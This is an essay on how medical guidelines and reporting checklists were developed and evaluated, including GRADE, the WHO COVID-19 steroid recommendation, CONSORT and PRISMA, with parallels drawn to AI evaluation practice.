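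Rating the evidence as a whole also involved judgement. The leaders of the two main reviews independently rated it as moderate, but for largely different reasons.

### From the rating to a recommendation

A panel can't decide whether to recommend a drug from its effects alone, even if it knows them with certainty. GRADE therefore adds an evidence-to-decision step, in which panels work through a fixed list of considerations and record a judgement on each. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) puts the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values first. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness come second, though they matter more when a panel is advising a whole health system.

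WHO told its panel members to set aside their own preferences and consider those of COVID-19 patients around the world. Two members had survived the disease, and their votes counted as much as anyone's. Evidence on the side effects of steroids came mostly from studies of other illnesses, such as sepsis. It suggested that the drugs would cause high blood sugar in about 46 more people per 1,000 and high sodium in 26 more. The panel thought most patients would accept these risks for a better chance of survival. The drugs were also cheap and available almost everywhere.

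Panels then make either a strong recommendation or a conditional (weak) one, and the wording shows which. "We recommend" introduces a strong recommendation. The panel used it for severe and critical patients, indicating that all or almost all of them would want steroids if fully informed. "We suggest" introduces a conditional recommendation, which means that most people would make this choice but many might reasonably not.

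**Voting.** The panel aimed for consensus but agreed on voting rules before the discussion began. A simple majority would decide whether to recommend for or against steroids, and a strong recommendation would need 80%. For severe and critical patients, 19 of the 23 members (83%) voted for a strong recommendation and four for a conditional one. If one of the 19 had voted for a conditional recommendation instead, support would have fallen to 78% and the recommendation would have been conditional. The *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on back pain and sciatica used a 60% vote to settle its panel's judgements when discussion failed.

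The four objected mainly that doctors had kept many eligible patients out of RECOVERY, with no detailed information about who those patients were, and that the COVID-19 trials contained little information about harms. Their colleagues replied that exclusions on this scale are normal in such trials, and that doctors had probably kept some patients out because those patients clearly needed steroids anyway. On harms, they pointed to the studies of other illnesses and to doctors' long experience with the drugs. A reader who finds the four more convincing can see exactly where to disagree, which wouldn't be possible from the 83% figure alone.

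For non-severe patients, the panel agreed without a vote to suggest not using steroids, although the certainty was low. Doctors had to decide either way, the best estimate pointed to harm, and treating everyone could have used up supplies that sicker patients needed. The panel expressed its doubt by making the recommendation conditional, which Guyatt advises whenever certainty is low, except in special circumstances.

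Three external reviewers, including people from Médecins Sans Frontières and another medical aid group, reviewed the guideline before publication. WHO released it on 2 September 2020, about ten weeks after RECOVERY's first report. Two days later, Lamontagne, Agoritsas and colleagues (2020) published a version in the *BMJ* as *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*. "Living" means that the panel revises it as new trials appear. According to *Therapeutics for COVID-19*, a later account of the project, the guideline had gone through 14 versions and still strongly recommended steroids for severe and critical illness.

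### How WHO came to work this way

WHO issued recommendations for decades before it worked this way. For *The use of evidence in WHO recommendations*, Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim (2007) interviewed directors or their delegates between September 2003 and February 2004 and analysed the answers from 16 departments that produced recommendations. Almost all convened experts, but only a few had used systematic reviews, and just one director reported grading the quality of the evidence. On possible harms, one director replied, "No harms are likely, since the recommendations were made by the top experts." Another complained that meetings usually ended with the lowest common denominator or the views of a "strong" person at the table.

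Oxman and colleagues also examined four WHO guidelines, on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood illness. Three had no methods section, and none explicitly linked its recommendations to evidence. All four appeared between 1997 and 2003, so they are a poor test of WHO's rules for writing guidelines, which its leadership approved only in 2003. But of 62 WHO documents indexed as guidelines in 2005, only two reported a systematic review, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. The editor of *The Lancet*, which published the interviews, told reporters the findings were "a pretty seismic event" (Imaging Technology News, 2007).

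WHO responded by creating a Guidelines Review Committee, which adopted GRADE, checks each guideline at the planning stage and again before publication, and can refuse approval. *World Health Organization Guideline Development* (Sinclair, Isba and colleagues, 2013) compared ten guidelines that the committee had approved with ten older ones from the same departments, using AGREE II, a standard scoring tool for guidelines. The average score for rigour rose from 30.7% to 68.3%. Seven of the ten pairs improved substantially, and the other three improved little or got worse.

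The assessors knew which guidelines were new, and WHO's methods might have improved anyway after the bad publicity. But Sinclair and colleagues also scored three recent documents that had not gone through the committee, and these did about as badly as the old ones. This suggests that the committee made a difference, although departments that avoid a review may be the ones that would have failed it. One director called the process a "monstrous bureaucracy", and some departments avoided it by calling a guideline a "policy brief" or a "meeting report".

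AGREE II mostly measures how well a guideline's authors followed and described a sound process, so higher scores don't show that the recommendations got better. A decade after the reform, guideline authors still had trouble getting from evidence to recommendations. Porgo, Ferri and Norris (2018), in *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines*, found that the committee approved only 23 of 88 finished guidelines at first submission between 2014 and 2017. In 54 of the other 65, the authors hadn't made clear why their recommendations were strong or weak. Most of these guidelines passed after revision, typically within a month or two.

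### The 2011 standards

In the United States, Congress asked in 2008 for a study of how to develop guidelines, which led to the Institute of Medicine's eight standards for trustworthy ones. One of the eight covers conflicts of interest. Under the others, guideline developers should:

- make public how they wrote and funded the guideline
- put clinicians, experts in research methods and people the guideline will affect on the panel, including a current or former patient
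- use systematic reviews that meet a companion set of standards
- explain the reasoning behind each recommendation, rate the evidence and the strength of the recommendation separately, and describe any differences of opinion
- say precisely what doctors should do and when, and word strong recommendations so that someone can check whether doctors comply
- show the draft to outside reviewers and the public, and keep a written record of why they did or didn't act on each reviewer's comments
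- give a date for the next review, and update the guideline when important new evidence appears

The WHO steroid document does well on the requirement about differences of opinion, which panels might be most tempted to skip. However, the standards themselves rest partly on expert consensus, and the committee that wrote them expected others to test their reliability and validity.

The Institute also accepts a systematic review that finds no good studies, as long as the panel discloses the gap and explains how far it relied on opinion or experience.

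### What the model needs, and whether AI evaluation has it

The steroid panel could combine trials because researchers in several countries had given similar drugs to similar patients and counted deaths about four weeks later. GRADE needs comparable studies like these and a measurable outcome that people care about.

For AI evaluation, the outcome is probably the harder of the two. Suppose a panel asks whether testers should have to publish their prompts. The population could be published tests of language models, the intervention a rule requiring disclosure, and the comparison current practice. One measurable outcome is how close an independent team gets to the published score when it repeats the test. But a repeatable score can still be a bad guide to how the model behaves in use. The counterpart of survival would be something like whether the score predicted that behaviour, or whether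 people who relied on it made better decisions, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

Comparable studies also seem scarce. Researchers have measured how much scores change with the wording of a prompt, for example, but on different models and benchmarks, so it isn't clear what an average of their results would mean. The systematic review in *Evaluation Cards* covers evaluation practices, not estimates of what each practice achieves. Developers also replace their models every few months, whereas dexamethasone is the same drug it was in 2020. In GRADE's terms, a finding about a model from 2024 is indirect evidence about its successors, and a strict reviewer would lower the rating for that alone.

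So for most questions, the research probably doesn't yet supply either. The most likely exceptions are narrow technical questions, such as how often an AI grader agrees with human graders. AI evaluation experiments are much quicker than drug trials, since a team can run the same test on a dozen models in a day and doesn't have to follow patients over time. If several teams agreed on a design, they could build a body of comparable studies fairly quickly.

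In the meantime, a panel could follow the Institute's standards and label most of its advice as conditional. It needn't do this for the few proposals for AI evaluation that are common sense, such as that testers should say which version of a model they tested. Such proposals don't need a randomized trial to support them, and some of the WHO staff whom Sinclair and colleagues interviewed resented having to search for evidence when a recommendation was common sense.

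## Reporting checklists: how CONSORT and PRISMA were written

Many items on a reporting checklist are common sense, such as explaining how a trial's researchers randomized participants. But a review of 122 trials of a common class of antidepressants found only one report that described randomization adequately, according to *The CONSORT statement* (Moher, Schulz and Altman, 2001).

Criticism of medical research long predates concern about how it is reported. In 1929 Halbert Dunn, a doctor who worked as a statistician, examined 200 papers and concluded that about half should never have been published as they stood. *A history of the evolution of guidelines for reporting medical research* (Altman and Simera, 2015) links the later concern about reporting to the rise of systematic reviews, since reviewers can't appraise a trial if its report leaves out the methods. In 1982 DerSimonian and colleagues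 suggested that journal editors give authors a list of things to report. A few such guidelines were published in 1989 and 1990, mostly for peer reviewers, but had very little effect.

### Two proposals and a hard-to-read paper

In 1993 a group of researchers and editors met to design a scale for scoring the quality of trials. Early in the meeting Tom Chalmers, a pioneer of randomized trials, argued that poor reporting was undermining any attempt to assess quality. In Clinical Trials Ontario's *The CONSORT 2025 statement*, a participant recalls that reports were so inadequate that assessing the trials was "virtually impossible". The group therefore dropped the scale and wrote recommendations on reporting, which it called SORT (Standards of Reporting Trials). A second group, known as Asilomar, was working on the same problem independently. Both groups published their proposals in leading medical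 journals in December 1994, and their lists overlapped but differed in emphasis.

The medical journal *JAMA* then tested SORT by printing a trial report that used each item on the list as the heading of a short section, and asked readers for their reactions. The format made the article longer and harder to read, and most people thought the experiment had failed. In a letter to the journal, *Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials* (1995), one reader welcomed the attempt but called the format "cumbersome".

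Drummond Rennie, *JAMA*'s deputy editor, suggested that the two groups combine their proposals. Their representatives met in Chicago and wrote CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which appeared in 1996. It consisted of 21 items and a flow chart (Altman, 1996, *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*, *BMJ*).

Since 2001, authors have filled in the checklist as a separate form, giving the page where they report each item, so the article can keep the journal's usual structure. This approach may be useful to the AI evaluators who could not agree in San Diego on how flexible a report template should be, because it specifies what to disclose without dictating the report's layout.

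### How the authors chose the items

The best-supported item on the list concerns allocation concealment. This means that the person who enrols patients in a trial can't find out which treatment the next patient will get. Suppose a doctor can hold an envelope up to the light and see that the next patient will get the new drug. If the doctor hopes the drug will succeed, he or she may keep a frail patient out of the trial and enrol a stronger one. The two groups then differ from the start, even though a computer generated the sequence at random. (Blinding, by contrast, begins after the assignment.)

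Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), using 250 trials on pregnancy and childbirth from 33 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. Compared with trials that reported adequate concealment, trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 41%, and those with unclear concealment by 30%. Trials without double-blinding exaggerated it by 17% compared with double-blinded trials.

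The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio compares the treated group's odds with the other group's. If a drug does nothing, and 50 of every 100 patients have a bad outcome with or without it, the true odds ratio is 1. If poor concealment reduces that ratio by 41%, to 0.59, about 37 of every 100 treated patients will seem to have the bad outcome, compared with 50 of every 100 untreated patients, and the useless drug will look very good. With unclear concealment, about 41 of every 100 treated patients would seem to have the bad outcome.

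The result for unclear concealment is the better argument for a reporting checklist. Trials with unclear concealment had results closer to those of the badly concealed trials than the well-concealed ones, so a missing detail was a warning sign. If authors had concealed the assignments and only forgotten to mention it, the results should have been about the same as in the well-concealed trials.

This was an observational study, though. Researchers who conceal assignments badly may also run other parts of a trial badly, and Schulz and colleagues adjusted for other aspects of quality, but only those they could measure. They also found no exaggeration in trials that had excluded patients after randomization, but suspected that this was because authors did not report their exclusions fully, which would mean that poor reporting was hampering research on what authors should report.

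Few other items have evidence this direct. In 2001 the CONSORT group said it had chosen items either because research linked their omission to biased results or because readers need the information to judge a trial. In *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines*, Moher, Schulz and colleagues (2010) acknowledge that most items rest only on a consensus that the information matters, sometimes with evidence that authors often leave it out. One item, putting the word "randomized" in the title, is included only to help people find the trial.

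AI evaluators could attempt a study like the one by Schulz and colleagues. They would collect published scores for the same models on the same benchmarks and check whether scores tend to be higher in reports that omit a detail such as the number of attempts. If so, the case for requiring that detail would rest on evidence as well as common sense.

### The flow diagram

The CONSORT flow diagram shows what happened to everyone in a trial between enrolment and the final analysis. In 1998, the trial methodologist Curtis Meinert pointed out that the original version did not show how many people entered each phase. The 2001 version therefore has four stages and includes the number of patients in the main analysis.

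Suppose researchers consider 500 patients for a trial. They exclude 300 (200 don't meet the entry criteria and 100 decline) and randomize the other 200.

| Stage | New drug | Old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation: patients assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Follow-up: patients who dropped out | 20 | 4 |
| Analysis: patients included | 80 | 96 |

In each group, 48 patients are known to have recovered. If the researchers count only the patients who stayed, they can report a recovery rate of 60% on the new drug (48 of 80) and 50% on the old one (48 of 96). But if none of the 24 who dropped out recovered, the rate is 48% in both groups, and the new drug has no advantage. If all 24 recovered, the rates are 68% and 52%. A reader who sees only the 60% and 50% has no reason to suspect a problem, but the diagram shows that five times as many people dropped out on the new drug.

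The diagram also helps readers see whether the researchers performed an "intention-to-treat" analysis, which keeps all patients in their assigned groups, whatever treatment they received. Altman and Simera call the diagram the most widely adopted CONSORT recommendation, though published versions often lack some of the numbers.

A similar diagram would suit a benchmark. Suppose a model answers 620 of 1,000 questions correctly, but software errors stop it from finishing 100 of the others. It scores 62% if the tester counts the unfinished questions as wrong and 69% if the tester drops them.

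### The revisions of 2001 and 2010

Thirteen members of the CONSORT group met in May 1999 to revise the checklist, and the group finished the revision after another meeting a year later. The new checklist had 22 items. *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published it at about the same time, and *BMC Medical Research Methodology* carried it as well. The journals waived their copyright so that anyone could use it.

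The group worried that a bare list would seem dogmatic, so it published a long companion paper, the "explanation and elaboration", with the checklist. For each item, this paper gave an example of good reporting from a real article, the reasons for including the item, and any evidence on bias or on how often authors leave the information out.

In 2001 the group still considered some details desirable but not essential, including approval by an ethics committee, the trial's registration number and its sources of funding. Treating funding this way looks awkward in hindsight, because four drug companies had helped pay for the group's meetings and two contributors worked for drug companies. But the group was trying to keep the list short, and it treated ethics approval and registration the same way.

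According to *CONSORT 2010*, the next revision followed an expert meeting in January 2007. Its 25 items now included registration, funding and any changes to the trial's outcomes after the trial began. By then there was evidence that authors often failed to report the outcomes they had specified in their protocols, the plans they write before a trial starts. Researchers who are free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results can usually find something to report, even if the drug is useless. If they measure 20 independent outcomes of such a drug, and each has a 5% chance of a falsely significant result, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

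Schulz, Altman and Moher also hoped that the *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (2010) would lead to better trials, because researchers who ran a bad trial should find it harder to publish without revealing its flaws.

### The 2025 revision

In January 2020, the group behind CONSORT merged with the group behind SPIRIT, a similar checklist for trial protocols. The two checklists overlapped, and the merged group wanted the same requirements to apply when researchers plan a trial and when they report it. It published the new CONSORT in April 2025. Hopewell and colleagues describe the process.

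The team searched the literature for comments on the 2010 version of CONSORT and suggestions for changing it. It also built a database of research relevant to CONSORT and to bias in trials. The people who led the writing of several existing extensions, which adapt or add to CONSORT for particular purposes, sent recommendations. From these sources, the team drew up a list of possible changes to the 2010 checklist.

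Participants in a three-round online Delphi survey rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with including each item. They could also comment and propose new items. There were 317 respondents in the first round, 303 in the second and 290 in the third. The team recruited them through professional societies, its own networks and a form on the project's website. The original 317 included 198 statisticians, epidemiologists and other methods specialists, 73 people who run trials, 58 clinicians, 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives, with some people in more than one category.

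Thirty invited experts met online for two days in March 2023 to discuss the survey results. The organizers set no threshold for consensus. When the experts disagreed, the organizers polled them anonymously, but the polls were only advisory.

The executive group met in Oxford in April 2023 to settle the wording. It then asked the 30 experts to check that the draft reflected what they had agreed, and revised it again.

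CONSORT is one of medicine's most influential consensus documents, so its lack of a threshold for agreement is surprising. The ACCORD committee set its own in advance. Without one, the CONSORT team could give weight to a good argument from a minority, and it had an unusually large survey to guide it. However, readers have no rule for checking the final list and must trust that the experts and the executive group judged the discussion fairly.

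The team revised three items and deleted one, on how far the results apply to other patients, which is now part of the item on limitations. It also added seven, which cover:

- where readers can find the patients' anonymized data and the statistical code
- the authors' conflicts of interest
- how patients or the public helped to design, run or report the trial
- which hospitals and staff were eligible to deliver the treatment
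- how the researchers defined and assessed harms
- which patients each analysis includes, and how the researchers handled missing data
- how staff delivered the treatments in practice, and what other care patients received

The resulting list has 30 items, or 42 counting the lettered parts separately. It appeared in several journals, including the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *PLoS Medicine* and *Nature Medicine*.

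### From QUOROM to PRISMA

The success of CONSORT encouraged people to write similar checklists for other kinds of study. The meeting that produced QUOROM (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses) took place in October 1996, a few months after CONSORT came out. Five of QUOROM's six named authors had also written CONSORT. Two members of the executive group tested the draft on students taking a course on systematic reviews and revised it in response to their comments. *The Lancet* published it in 1999.

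QUOROM covered only meta-analyses of randomized trials, a scope that soon became too narrow. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (Liberati, Altman and colleagues, 2009) explains that reviewers were increasingly summarizing other kinds of evidence. Ideas about how to do a review had also changed. For example, reviewers had begun to judge the risk of bias separately for each outcome. If patients in a trial know what they are taking, the count of deaths may still be reliable, but the patients' own ratings of pain could be badly biased.

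To prepare for a two-day meeting in 2005, the developers reviewed studies of how well authors report systematic reviews. The new version came out in 2009 as PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses). The new name reflected the wider scope, since a systematic review need not include a meta-analysis. Five journals published it. One coordinated the editing, and the others accepted its peer reviews and copy-editing to save work.

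PRISMA 2020 replaced the 2009 version after another decade of changes in methods and terminology. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) presents a 27-item checklist, an expanded version with details for each item, a separate checklist for abstracts, and new flow diagrams. One diagram is for updated reviews, which have to account for both new studies and those from the earlier review. As with CONSORT, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* gives the reasons for each item and examples from published reviews.

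### EQUATOR and the advice to developers

By the mid-2000s many checklists existed, but authors still weren't following them closely. In March 2006 Altman and Simera began a project to promote them, with a year's funding from Britain's National Health Service. That spring, 27 people from 10 countries, including checklist developers, editors and research funders, met in Oxford. The project became the EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research), which officially launched in June 2008. It runs courses and a free online library of reporting checklists, and has centres in Britain, France, Canada, Australasia and China, according to EQUATOR Network's *History*.

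The EQUATOR library listed 282 checklists in September 2015 and 468 by 2022, according to *Ten simple rules for good research practice*. About ten are general, such as CONSORT and PRISMA, while most deal with a medical specialty or a narrow aspect of research. For example, *Reporting of dog-assisted intervention trials* (2026) extends CONSORT and SPIRIT to trials of therapy involving dogs. As of 2015, EQUATOR did not exclude checklists based on how their developers had written them, so a listing did not guarantee quality.

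Moher and colleagues wrote their 2010 guidance partly because a systematic review of 81 checklists had found that many developers used inadequate methods. They set out 18 steps for developing a checklist. Developers should first check that nobody has already written a suitable one, then review the evidence on what authors leave out and what causes bias. After a Delphi survey, they should hold a meeting of one to three days with no more than about 30 people, because larger groups discuss less freely. Participants should decide what information the checklist will require and leave the wording until later. A small group then writes the checklist, an accompanying article of about 2,000 words, and an explanation paper of 10,000 to 20,000 words. Moher and colleagues advise against publishing the checklist and article until the explanation paper is ready.

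They put the cost at about 120,000 Canadian dollars: at least 10,000 for preparation, about 75,000 for the meeting and at least 35,000 for the writing group. After publication, developers should ask for criticism, encourage journals to tell authors exactly what they expect, and evaluate whether the checklist has any effect. Few developers had done this evaluation.

The advice draws on the authors' experience with more than ten checklists over 16 years. They say there is no single best approach, and they had not compared checklists written in different ways.

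### Why these checklists may have lasted

CONSORT has been in use for 30 years. By 2008 well over 200 journals had endorsed it, according to *Endorsement of the CONSORT Statement by high impact factor medical journals*. Altman and Simera list reasons for its success, and Moher and colleagues recommend many of the same practices. The table lists the main practices and the date CONSORT first adopted each.

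| Feature | Date | How it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Journal editors among the authors | 1996 | Editors can introduce the checklist at their own journals |
| A list limited to essentials | 1996 | Authors can complete it without too much work |
| Evidence behind the items, where it exists | 1996 | Authors have a reason to comply other than the group's authority |
| A standing group that revises the list | By 1999 | The list can keep up with new methods and criticism |
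| Publication in several journals at once | 2001 | People who read different journals all see it |
| An explanation paper with examples | 2001 | Authors can see what a good answer looks like |
| Extensions | 2004 | Researchers with unusual designs don't need to write a rival list |

These are hypotheses, largely from the people who wrote the checklists, and there is no control group to show what would have happened without each feature.

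CONSORT's explanation paper and its simultaneous publication in several journals can't explain its early success, because major editorial organizations already supported it before either appeared, though both may have helped later. Editors' involvement may not be enough on its own either, since editors took part in both SORT and Asilomar, which leading journals published, and neither proposal lasted two years. But the two groups replaced their own proposals so quickly that neither had much chance to succeed separately. Having one list instead of two may also have mattered.

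The claim about short lists is harder to assess because CONSORT has grown from 21 items to 30 without obviously losing support. Extensions may also add more items for a trial to report, since a single trial can fall under several of them. Hopewell and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ghosn and colleagues, which found that the extensions could create a lot of work for authors.

Alternatively, CONSORT may have succeeded mainly because it covers randomized trials. Doctors and regulators rely heavily on these trials, and a few prestigious journals publish many of the most important ones, so any competent checklist backed by those journals might have spread. If so, AI evaluators could copy every other feature of CONSORT and still not see their checklist widely adopted, because developers publish their own model reports and don't need an editor's permission.

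Researchers could test some of these ideas with EQUATOR's library by comparing checklists for similarly common types of study. They could check, for example, whether checklists with an explanation paper won more endorsements than those without. They would need to account for funding, because better-funded groups probably both include more of these features and do more to promote their checklists. A randomized experiment would test the explanation paper more convincingly. Researchers could give half of a group of authors the bare checklist and the other half the checklist with examples, then compare what they write.

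## Did reporting improve? Comparisons of published papers and randomized trials of enforcement

By 2012 more than 600 journals endorsed CONSORT, and by 2017 other papers had cited the PRISMA checklist more than 19,000 times. The checklists had spread, but that doesn't show that papers got better. Most researchers who have studied whether they did have compared papers from journals that endorse a checklist with papers from journals that don't, or earlier papers with later ones. A few teams have run randomized trials, and their results are less favorable to the checklists than those of the comparisons.

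### Journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that didn't

The largest comparison is a Cochrane review, which Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) summarize in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*. It combines 50 evaluations covering 16,604 randomized trials and uses 27 measures of complete reporting: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding, and an overall score.

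Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures. On five of them, including the overall score, the difference was statistically significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers had chosen. The table shows the other four significant measures and the two items on which endorsing journals did no better. A figure of 1 means that adequate reporting was equally common in both groups.

| What the trial report describes | Endorsing journals relative to others | 99% confidence interval |
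|---|---|---|
| How staff concealed the next assignment | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| The scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Which patients were eligible | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 |

If 30 of every 100 trial reports in other journals described concealment adequately, about 54 of every 100 in endorsing journals would. This is encouraging because concealment is the item best supported by evidence. The small gain for scientific background was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers left out evaluations that did not quite fit their definition of endorsement.

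However, journals were not randomly assigned to endorse CONSORT. Suppose that trials with a professional statistician on the team describe concealment 60% of the time and other trials 20% of the time, wherever they are published. If statisticians worked on three-quarters of the trials in endorsing journals and a quarter of those elsewhere, the rates would be 50% and 30%, a ratio of 1.67, even if endorsement had no effect.

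The comparison could also understate CONSORT's effect. Anyone can read the checklist for free, and authors who have learned to follow it will presumably do so wherever they publish. If an endorsing journal rejects their paper, they may send the same carefully reported manuscript to a journal that has never mentioned CONSORT. The checklist would then have improved papers in both groups.

Eleven evaluations compared the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT, which avoided the problem of differences between journals. But authors may have been learning to report trials better during those years anyway. For 15 of the 27 measures, fewer than five evaluations had data.

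Endorsement could also mean anything from requiring a completed checklist to having once published an editorial in favour of CONSORT. Turner and colleagues could not find out how many journals checked that authors complied. Three of the five researchers disclosed that they had led CONSORT since it began, and the group concluded only that endorsement "may benefit" reporting. There is less evidence for other checklists. A 2014 review by Stevens and colleagues looked at nine of them and was inconclusive, according to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (2024).

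### Three decades of trial reports

Cochrane reviewers rate a trial's risk of bias as low, high or unclear on each of several points, choosing "unclear" when the report doesn't give enough information. Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time*, collected these ratings for 20,920 trials. They treated "unclear" as a sign of poor reporting and "high" as a sign of inadequate methods. In the table, the adequate share is the remainder.

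| | Published 1986–1990 | Published 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Random sequence:** unclear | 69.1% | 31.2% |
| inadequate | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| adequate | 26.3% | 65.6% |
| **Concealment:** unclear | 70.1% | 44.6% |
| inadequate | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| adequate | 20.1% | 49.0% |

Reporting improved a great deal, although more than two in five recent reports still left concealment unclear. It is harder to tell whether researchers also ran their trials better. Among reports clear enough to judge, the share with inadequate concealment fell from 32.7% to 11.6%. Trials may have improved, but the share would also have fallen if researchers who already concealed allocation simply began reporting it.

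In the late 1980s, the true share of badly concealed trials could have been anywhere from 9.8%, if every unclear trial was well concealed, to 79.9%, if none was. By 2011–2014 the range was 6.4% to 51.0%. These ranges overlap, so the ratings alone can't prove that conduct improved. The 1995 study by Schulz and colleagues suggests that it did, because its unclear trials resembled the badly concealed ones. If many of the unclear trials were badly concealed, such trials became much less common.

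One measure got slightly worse. The share of trials at high risk of bias because patients or staff knew who got which treatment rose from 31.0% to 36.1%. Perhaps more of the later trials tested treatments that are hard to disguise, such as exercise programmes.

Several things could have caused the overall improvement. CONSORT appeared in 1996, journals later began to require researchers to register trials in advance, and Cochrane's reviews made gaps in trial reports more embarrassing. A sudden improvement soon after 1996 would be better evidence for CONSORT than a difference between two periods 25 years apart.

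Dechartres and colleagues also found that concealment was unclear in 38.0% of trials in the most frequently cited journals, compared with 73.4% in journals too rarely cited to have an official citation score. Prestigious journals may enforce checklists more, but they can also choose among better papers, and reviewers may rate a trial more leniently because it appeared in a famous journal. The ratings are also somewhat subjective. When two Cochrane reviews rated the same trial, they agreed about its concealment only 75% of the time. But the general trend is probably real, since *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, which covers trials published from 1966 to 2018, also found an improvement.

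### Systematic reviews after PRISMA

The evidence on PRISMA is weaker, despite its popularity. Page and Moher (2017), in *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items*, found 100 studies of PRISMA and its extensions, all observational. In 57 of these, researchers compared a total of 6,487 systematic reviews with the checklist.

Page and Moher looked separately at 2,382 reviews published after PRISMA came out in 2009. More than 80% complied with each of 12 items, most of which are easy, such as calling the paper a systematic review in its title. Fewer than two-thirds complied with each of nine others. Only 21% reported whether the review had a protocol or registration number, which readers need to check whether the authors changed their plans.

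Part of the trouble may be the wording of PRISMA's items. Under one item, reviewers had to report how they had assessed the risk of bias in each study, whether they had done so for the whole study or for each outcome, and how they would use the results. A reviewer who reported only two of these would fail the item. An AI evaluation checklist would have the same problem if it put "the prompt, settings and tools" in a single item.

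These figures show how many reviews complied but not how many would have complied without PRISMA. Most of the studies did not separate reviews from before and after 2009, so Page and Moher could not properly compare the two periods. Nobody had run a controlled study of whether PRISMA worked, which Page and Moher called surprising because nobody could bring a drug to market on such evidence.

### What the NIH conferences changed

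Consensus conferences were more ambitious than checklists, because their organizers wanted to change how doctors treated patients. Kosecoff and colleagues at RAND evaluated the NIH program in the 1980s by examining hospital records from before and after several conferences. They reported in 1987 that the conferences had mostly failed to change what doctors did, although a fair number of the intended doctors had heard about them.

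This was another before-and-after comparison. Medical practice tends to change over time for many reasons, so such a comparison can easily overstate a conference's effect by counting changes that were already under way. RAND still found little change, which makes its result more convincing.

Doctors may have ignored the advice, or, if Solomon is right that the conferences usually came after specialists had settled the question, some may already have been following it. Either way, publishing an agreed statement had little effect by itself, and most journals that endorse a checklist have done little more than that.

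### Asking authors and reviewers to use a checklist

A randomized trial avoids the problem of differences between journals because it divides each journal's manuscripts by chance. The largest one tested enforcement of ARRIVE, a reporting checklist for animal experiments. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomized 1,689 manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, which encouraged authors to follow ARRIVE but did not require a completed checklist. For half of the manuscripts, staff emailed the authors that they had to complete the checklist, with page numbers, before peer review could begin.

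The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors who did not know which group each belonged to compared them with the checklist. No paper in either group complied fully. The typical paper met 39.5% of the relevant requirements if its authors had received the request and 36.8% if they had not. Reporting improved significantly on only one of the checklist's 38 parts, the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, which 74.1% of papers in the checklist group described, compared with 52.1% in the other group.

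Full compliance was a very demanding main outcome, since a paper that went from reporting 10 of the 38 parts to reporting 30 would not have counted as a success. The detailed results were a little better. Reporting was more common in the checklist group for 29 parts and less common for six, though nearly all the differences were small. For example, 7.5% of papers in the checklist group explained how the researchers had chosen the number of animals, compared with 3.5% in the other group. The request may therefore have had a slight general effect. It also added about three days to the typical time a manuscript spent in the editorial office.

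The journal required authors to complete the checklist, and only 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group lacked a completed form. But nobody at the journal compared the forms with the manuscripts, so an author could give a page number for information that was missing or incomplete.

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials that tested whether reminding reviewers what to check makes reporting more complete. In the first, at seven journals, reviewers of half the manuscripts received an email listing ten important and often neglected CONSORT items and asking them to check each one. The second, at *BMJ Open*, did the same for trial protocols, using ten SPIRIT items.

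Authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items in the 243 published trial reports when reviewers received the email, and 66.6% when they did not. The difference of 2.7 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 8.0, so a large benefit is unlikely. In the 178 published protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers have little time for extra tasks, and that many know no more about reporting checklists than authors do. Some may also have missed the emailed reminder, because the journals could not include it in their usual instructions. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar result from an earlier trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. Suggesting checklists to the ordinary reviewers had no significant effect, while adding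 a statistician to the reviewers improved the papers.

### Helping authors while they write

Authors may not want to revise a paper once they have submitted it. *Impact of an online writing aid tool* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) therefore tested help with the first draft. In Paris, 41 master's and doctoral students each received the protocol of a real trial and had four hours to write six parts of a methods section. For three parts, chosen at random, an online tool showed the relevant CONSORT item, a list of the details to include and an example of good reporting. Students wrote the other three in an empty text box.

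Assessors scored each part from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the student had used the tool. The average was 7.1 with the tool and 5.0 without it. Scores for describing the trial's design improved most, from 2.7 to 8.1. Scores for blinding and outcomes did not clearly improve, as students described these fairly well without the tool.

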